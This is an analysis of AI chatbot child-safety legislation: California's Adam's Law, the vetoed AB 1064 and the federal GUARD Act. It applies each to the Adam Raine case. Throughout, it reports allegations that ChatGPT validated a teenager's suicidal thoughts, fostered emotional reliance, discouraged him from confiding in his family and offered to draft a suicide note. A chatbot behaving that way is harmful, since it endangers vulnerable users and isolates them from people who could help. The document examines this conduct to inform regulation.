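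The Senate approved the final version of SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. The Raines called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward" in *A Victory for Children*, published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with 12 other child-safety bills, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). AB 2023 went no further because SB 1119 had made it unnecessary.

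### What Adam's Law requires

The table compares AB 1064 with the enacted text of Adam's Law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces.

| Subject | AB 1064, vetoed | Adam's Law, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those with all three listed features | Those covered by SB 243, including general-purpose chatbots |
| Main rule | No access for minors if the chatbot is foreseeably capable of any of six harms | Access for minors, with safeguards and "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of behaviour |
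| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Memory between conversations | No separate rule | Off by default, with an exception from age 16 if the operator has effective safeguards |
| Alerts to parents | None | One of two options in an imminent crisis; a duty, if practicable, after known serious self-harm or death |
| Independent audits | None | First due by January 2029, then every two years |
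| Government penalties | $25,000 per violation | Per affected child, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |
| Private right of action | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages, with no mention of punitive damages |

Adam's Law keeps much of AB 1064's list of harms, including encouraging self-harm and discouraging a child from seeking help, but drops the "foreseeably capable" standard. An operator whose chatbot encourages self-harm can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures to prevent this. That answers the objection about a ban, but it also allows a chatbot with known weaknesses to stay on the market.

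Operators must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and try to reduce them. For age assurance, they can use the age signal that phones and computers will send under another California law, or give every user the children's protections.

Most duties begin on 1 July 2027. By January 2028 the attorney general must set up a system for public complaints. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

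The dates in Adam's Law seem to leave a gap in protection for minors. It repeals SB 243's provisions for known minors but sets no later date for the repeal, which would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2027. For the next six months, operators would not have to give minors SB 243's break reminders or follow its rule on sexual content, although the suicide protocol would still apply.

### How the two texts would apply to Adam's case

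Neither bill could have governed conversations that ended in April 2025. If AB 1064 had been in force, the Raines' allegations would have matched at least four of its six harms: encouraging self-harm, discouraging Adam from turning to his family, validating dangerous ideas and putting engagement before safety. OpenAI could have disputed whether ChatGPT's emotional questions were unprompted, since Adam had raised his feelings himself. It could also have denied knowing his age, because before 2027 the ban would have applied only if the operator had actual knowledge that the user was a child.

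The parties would also have disputed foreseeability. OpenAI's concession about long conversations came only after Adam's death, so his parents would have needed evidence that the company could have foreseen the problem earlier. With that evidence, they would not have needed to prove that OpenAI should have ended a particular conversation or alerted them, because offering Adam that version of ChatGPT would already have broken the law.

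Adam's Law would have let Adam Raine use ChatGPT with limits. If his daily chats really rose into the hundreds, the two-hour limit would probably have blocked many of them. Only a parent can change that limit, and unlike OpenAI's voluntary controls, it applies even when no parent has linked an account. The default ban on memory might have helped him less, because at 16 he was old enough for the exception.

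Some of the rules on chatbot behaviour closely match the allegations in the complaint. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to understand a child through a "special or unique relationship", encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging the child from confiding in a suitable adult. ChatGPT's alleged replies about Adam's brother, and about being the first place where someone saw him, are examples of what these rules are meant to prevent.

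The law's parental notice requirement is weaker than Padilla's office suggested when it described "provisions requiring notice to a parent" in the event of a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Under the enacted text, an operator that identifies such a threat must take "at least one" of two steps: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. OpenAI could therefore have complied without telling the Raines. A direct connection is more than a phone number on a screen, but Adam would still have had to choose to use it.

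Under a separate section, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot" must notify a parent if practicable, even if no account is linked. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Maria Raine testified that Adam attempted suicide several times in his last month. If OpenAI knew about these attempts from his chats, this section might have required it to contact his parents while he was still alive. OpenAI could have disputed what it "knew", as under SB 243, or argued that it had no practicable way to reach them.

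Adam's Law gives families a private right of action over breaches of the crisis protocol, the default settings and the rules on chatbot behaviour, but only public prosecutors can enforce the duty to notify parents after serious self-harm. Families also cannot use a violation as the basis for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which the Raines invoke in their suit. The law leaves other remedies intact, so a family in the Raines' position could still bring the same product-liability and negligence claims as they did.

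## The GUARD Act in Congress

Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025, six weeks before the GUARD Act was introduced. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired the hearing. The other witnesses were Megan Garcia and an anonymous mother from Texas, both of whom had sued Character.AI; a psychologist; and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media.

In his *Written Testimony* (2025), Raine told senators that ChatGPT had gone from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach". He said that when OpenAI's systems flag a user for suicide risk, the company does not notify the authorities, parents or regulators. He made one request, asking OpenAI rather than Congress to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

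Raine's answers to senators' questions were more specific, as Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) shows. He called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son. He argued that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, since it already refused to discuss some political topics. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether chatbots should be interacting with young users at all. Raine wondered whether "youth companionship AI" was needed, but said that at minimum a chatbot should never discuss suicide with a minor.

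Other witnesses' proposals were closer to the later GUARD Act. Garcia wanted age verification to keep under-18s off chatbots, and Torney asked for "no AI companions for minors". In written answers of 21 October, published as *Questions for the Record* (2025), Raine called for mandatory safety testing, transparency and "real penalties", but did not mention a ban on companions or any particular bill.

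### What the bill requires

Two days after the hearing, Hawley cited the parents' testimony when he demanded documents from OpenAI and four other companies, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). On 28 October he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced S. 3062, the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act. The bill had five cosponsors at first and 19 by May 2026.

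The bill would bar minors from using AI companions. To enforce the ban, companies would have to verify users' ages, and asking for a birth date would not be enough. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to tell users that it is not human and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. No chatbot could claim to be a licensed professional.

The bill also creates two crimes, one concerning sexual content and minors and the other concerning suicide, self-harm and violence. Both are punishable by a fine but not prison. A company commits the second crime if it offers a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that the chatbot behaves in the prohibited way. Reckless disregard roughly means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the company was certain of the harm. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting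 Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, summarizes the bill more narrowly than its text, mentioning only companies that act "knowingly".

The Judiciary Committee rewrote much of the bill before approving it. The table compares the introduced text (U.S. Congress, *GUARD Act*, 2025) with the committee's version (U.S. Congress, *GUARD Act*, 2026).

| Subject | Introduced, October 2025 | Committee version, May 2026 |
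|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Gives human-like responses and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and either shows attachment, responds to emotional disclosures or presents a lasting persona |
| Age verification | For every chatbot account | For AI companion accounts only |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
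| Suicide offence | Offering a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, whatever the user's age | Offering a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide |
| Maximum criminal fine | $100,000 per offence | $250,000 per offence |
| Maximum civil penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |
| Private right of action | None | None |

The committee narrowed the bill and raised its penalties. Some news reports after the vote still described the earlier version. K-12 Dive, an education news site, cited $100,000 fines and age checks for every chatbot user.

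Under both versions, the US attorney general could seek civil penalties, and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation. Families could not sue under the act. At the September hearing Hawley had called letting victims sue "the reform we ought to start with", but he had put that proposal in a separate bill.

### Would ChatGPT have been an AI companion?

ChatGPT is an "artificial intelligence chatbot" under both versions of the bill because it accepts open-ended questions, generates its own answers and is not confined to a narrow purpose. Whether it was also an AI companion when Adam used it depends on the version of the bill.

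The definition in the bill as introduced depends on what a chatbot "is designed to" do. OpenAI would say it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant. The government could reply that OpenAI gave it a memory and allegedly instructed it to make users feel heard. The definition only requires that a chatbot be designed to "facilitate" emotional interaction, so the government would have a reasonable case. But it would have to win much the same argument about OpenAI's design choices that the Raines are now making in court.

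The committee's text defines an AI companion by how the chatbot behaves. It covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". Adam allegedly told ChatGPT about his loneliness and suicidal thoughts for months, and according to his father it called itself "still your friend". If the excerpts are representative, ChatGPT as Adam used it would almost certainly have met this definition.

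This could also bring back much of the age verification that the committee removed, because the definition applies to a chatbot as a whole rather than to a single conversation. If ChatGPT's behaviour towards users like Adam made it a companion, OpenAI would have to verify every user's age, change how ChatGPT behaved, or offer a separate version without the companion features.

The ban would have been the most important provision for Adam. OpenAI would have had to check his age before letting him use a companion, and then refuse him access. It could have argued under California's laws that it did not know he was 16, but not under the ban. If the checks worked, the ban would have prevented the alleged conversations more reliably than SB 243 or Adam's Law. Adam could still have used a chatbot for homework if it did not simulate a relationship.

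If ChatGPT had counted only as a chatbot, the bill would have required much less of OpenAI. The introduced text would have required the company to verify Adam's age but not to treat him differently afterwards. The committee's text would not have required age verification. Both versions would have required ChatGPT to tell him that it was an AI and did not provide psychological services. These disclosures, like SB 243's reminders, would probably have made little difference.

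The suicide offence applies to all chatbots, not only companions. The bill's original wording, "encourages, promotes, or coerces", fits the allegations that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and offered to draft a suicide note. The committee's wording is harder to satisfy because validating a minor's suicidal thoughts may not count as soliciting suicide, and "induces" would raise the issue of causation, which OpenAI already disputes.

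Prosecutors would also have to prove OpenAI's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. The hundreds of messages that its software allegedly flagged would help them, as would GPT-4o's poor results in longer conversations if the company knew of them at the time. Even after a conviction, a $250,000 fine would be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted many offences, and the bill does not define what counts as a single offence.

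Neither version of the bill would have required OpenAI to alert Adam's parents, end a conversation or refer him to a crisis line, and neither requires the safety testing Matthew Raine had asked for. His minimum demand was that chatbots never discuss suicide with minors. The bill is less strict, because it allows chatbots that are not companions to discuss suicide with minors as long as this does not amount to the criminal offence.

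### The Raines' endorsement

The Raines endorsed the GUARD Act in an April 2026 letter to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees. They wrote it with Garcia and Mandi Furniss, another mother who says a chatbot harmed her child, and hundreds of other people signed it, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. The parents wrote that the GUARD Act "creates meaningful, tangible protections for kids" and contrasted it with proposals that offered only "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support" or left most of the work to families.

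The parents' letter is much stronger evidence of support for the GUARD Act than Matthew's testimony, because he testified before the bill existed and asked for other things. The letter also shows that the family preferred the Act to the alternatives. But the parents wrote it before the committee approved its changes, so it does not show that they wanted the narrower definition of the suicide offence.

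The Raines probably attended the markup on 30 April, but the evidence for this is weaker. Axios reported beforehand that they "will be in attendance". Senator Hawley's office said in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents watched the committee approve the bill, but did not name them. Parents also attended the bill's launch in October 2025, but Hawley's office did not name them either, so that event is not evidence of the Raines' support.

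The committee voted 22 to 0, eWeek reported in *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. Hawley told his colleagues about the families in the room and said, "This has got to stop," according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

### Objections to the ban and the age checks

Civil liberties and privacy groups called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The libertarian Reason Foundation raised First Amendment concerns in *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*. It was criticising the bill as introduced, including its universal age checks and half-hourly reminders, which the committee later removed.

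Blumenthal had rejected the free-speech argument at the September hearing. He compared AI to a car with defective brakes and said that a service offered for profit was "not a First Amendment privilege of free expression". His point about profit seems too simple, because the First Amendment protects newspapers and films that are also sold for profit. The car comparison works better for design features, such as a chatbot's simulated affection, than for everything a chatbot might tell a teenager.

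The bill's findings call protecting children from AI companions "a compelling governmental interest". To survive strict scrutiny, a ban would have to serve such an interest and also be narrowly tailored to it. The committee added a clause to keep the rest of the act in force if a court struck down one part, so its members may have expected a legal challenge.

Age verification raises a separate problem because adults would also have to prove their age. The committee's text accepts age information from a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store if that information comes from verified identification. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that these methods still depend on a person's real identity. It argues that millions of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank, and that others may give up chatbots to protect their privacy.

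The committee's text also allows "any other commercially reasonable method" of determining that a user is an adult, which might include methods that do not require identification. Companies would have to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit and not sell it. Those rules reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it. Adam's Law, by contrast, lets companies avoid age checks by giving every user the children's protections.

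The bill's sponsors consider the checks necessary. Senator Tom Cotton, a cosponsor, argued that companies must use "proper age verification" to keep minors away from explicit material, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). The checks matter because a ban that a teenager could avoid by entering a false birth date would achieve little.

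Others object that minors would lose useful tools. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, criticises blanket bans in chatbot bills generally and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 for a similar reason. The sponsors answer that their bill bans only companion chatbots. How much teenagers would lose therefore depends on whether companies would offer them a chatbot without the companion features.

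The ban also has no exception for parents who want their child to use a companion. When a similar argument came up at the hearing, Hawley pointed to the Texas mother, who had set screen-time limits and parental controls but still could not protect her son. Raine wrote in October that shifting responsibility to parents was "offensive, and it's ineffective". Both make a good case that parental controls are not enough by themselves, but neither shows that a parent who knows the risks should have no choice.

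### Rival bills and state laws

The main competing bill in the Senate is the CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz (Republican) and Brian Schatz (Democrat) introduced in late April 2026. It would require AI companies to offer family accounts that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. It would also limit manipulative features and ban targeted advertising to minors. Axios reported that OpenAI approved of the approach, and that the parents criticised weaker proposals in their letter without naming this bill.

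Like OpenAI's own parental controls, family accounts would mainly help parents who already knew they needed them, and the Raines did not.

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that included family accounts for chatbots (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). In June, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat who had sent Raine written questions after the hearing, had introduced another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, to address harmful content and emotional dependence (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce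 bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

The House passed its own children's online safety package 267 to 117 in June. It left out a legal duty of care that senators consider essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported that the package's effect on state laws was also disputed and that negotiators planned changes to address Democrats' concerns.

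The GUARD Act would preserve any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the act itself. Adam's Law lets minors use companion chatbots, so a company might argue that the law is less protective. But the GUARD Act does not expressly override weaker state laws, and a company could obey both laws by keeping minors off AI companions and following California's rules for its other chatbots. California's suicide protocols, audits and private rights of action would therefore probably survive.

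### Where the bill stands

The GUARD Act has not become law. The Judiciary Committee formally sent it to the full Senate on 11 May 2026, and the Senate placed it on its calendar, the list of bills available for a vote. On the day of the markup, Hawley had called for a vote and House members had introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8623. As of early December, neither chamber appears to have voted on either version.

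In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders to vote on another of their bills, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election. The GUARD Act's unanimous committee vote suggests that it could get the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, but it still needs time on the floor. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
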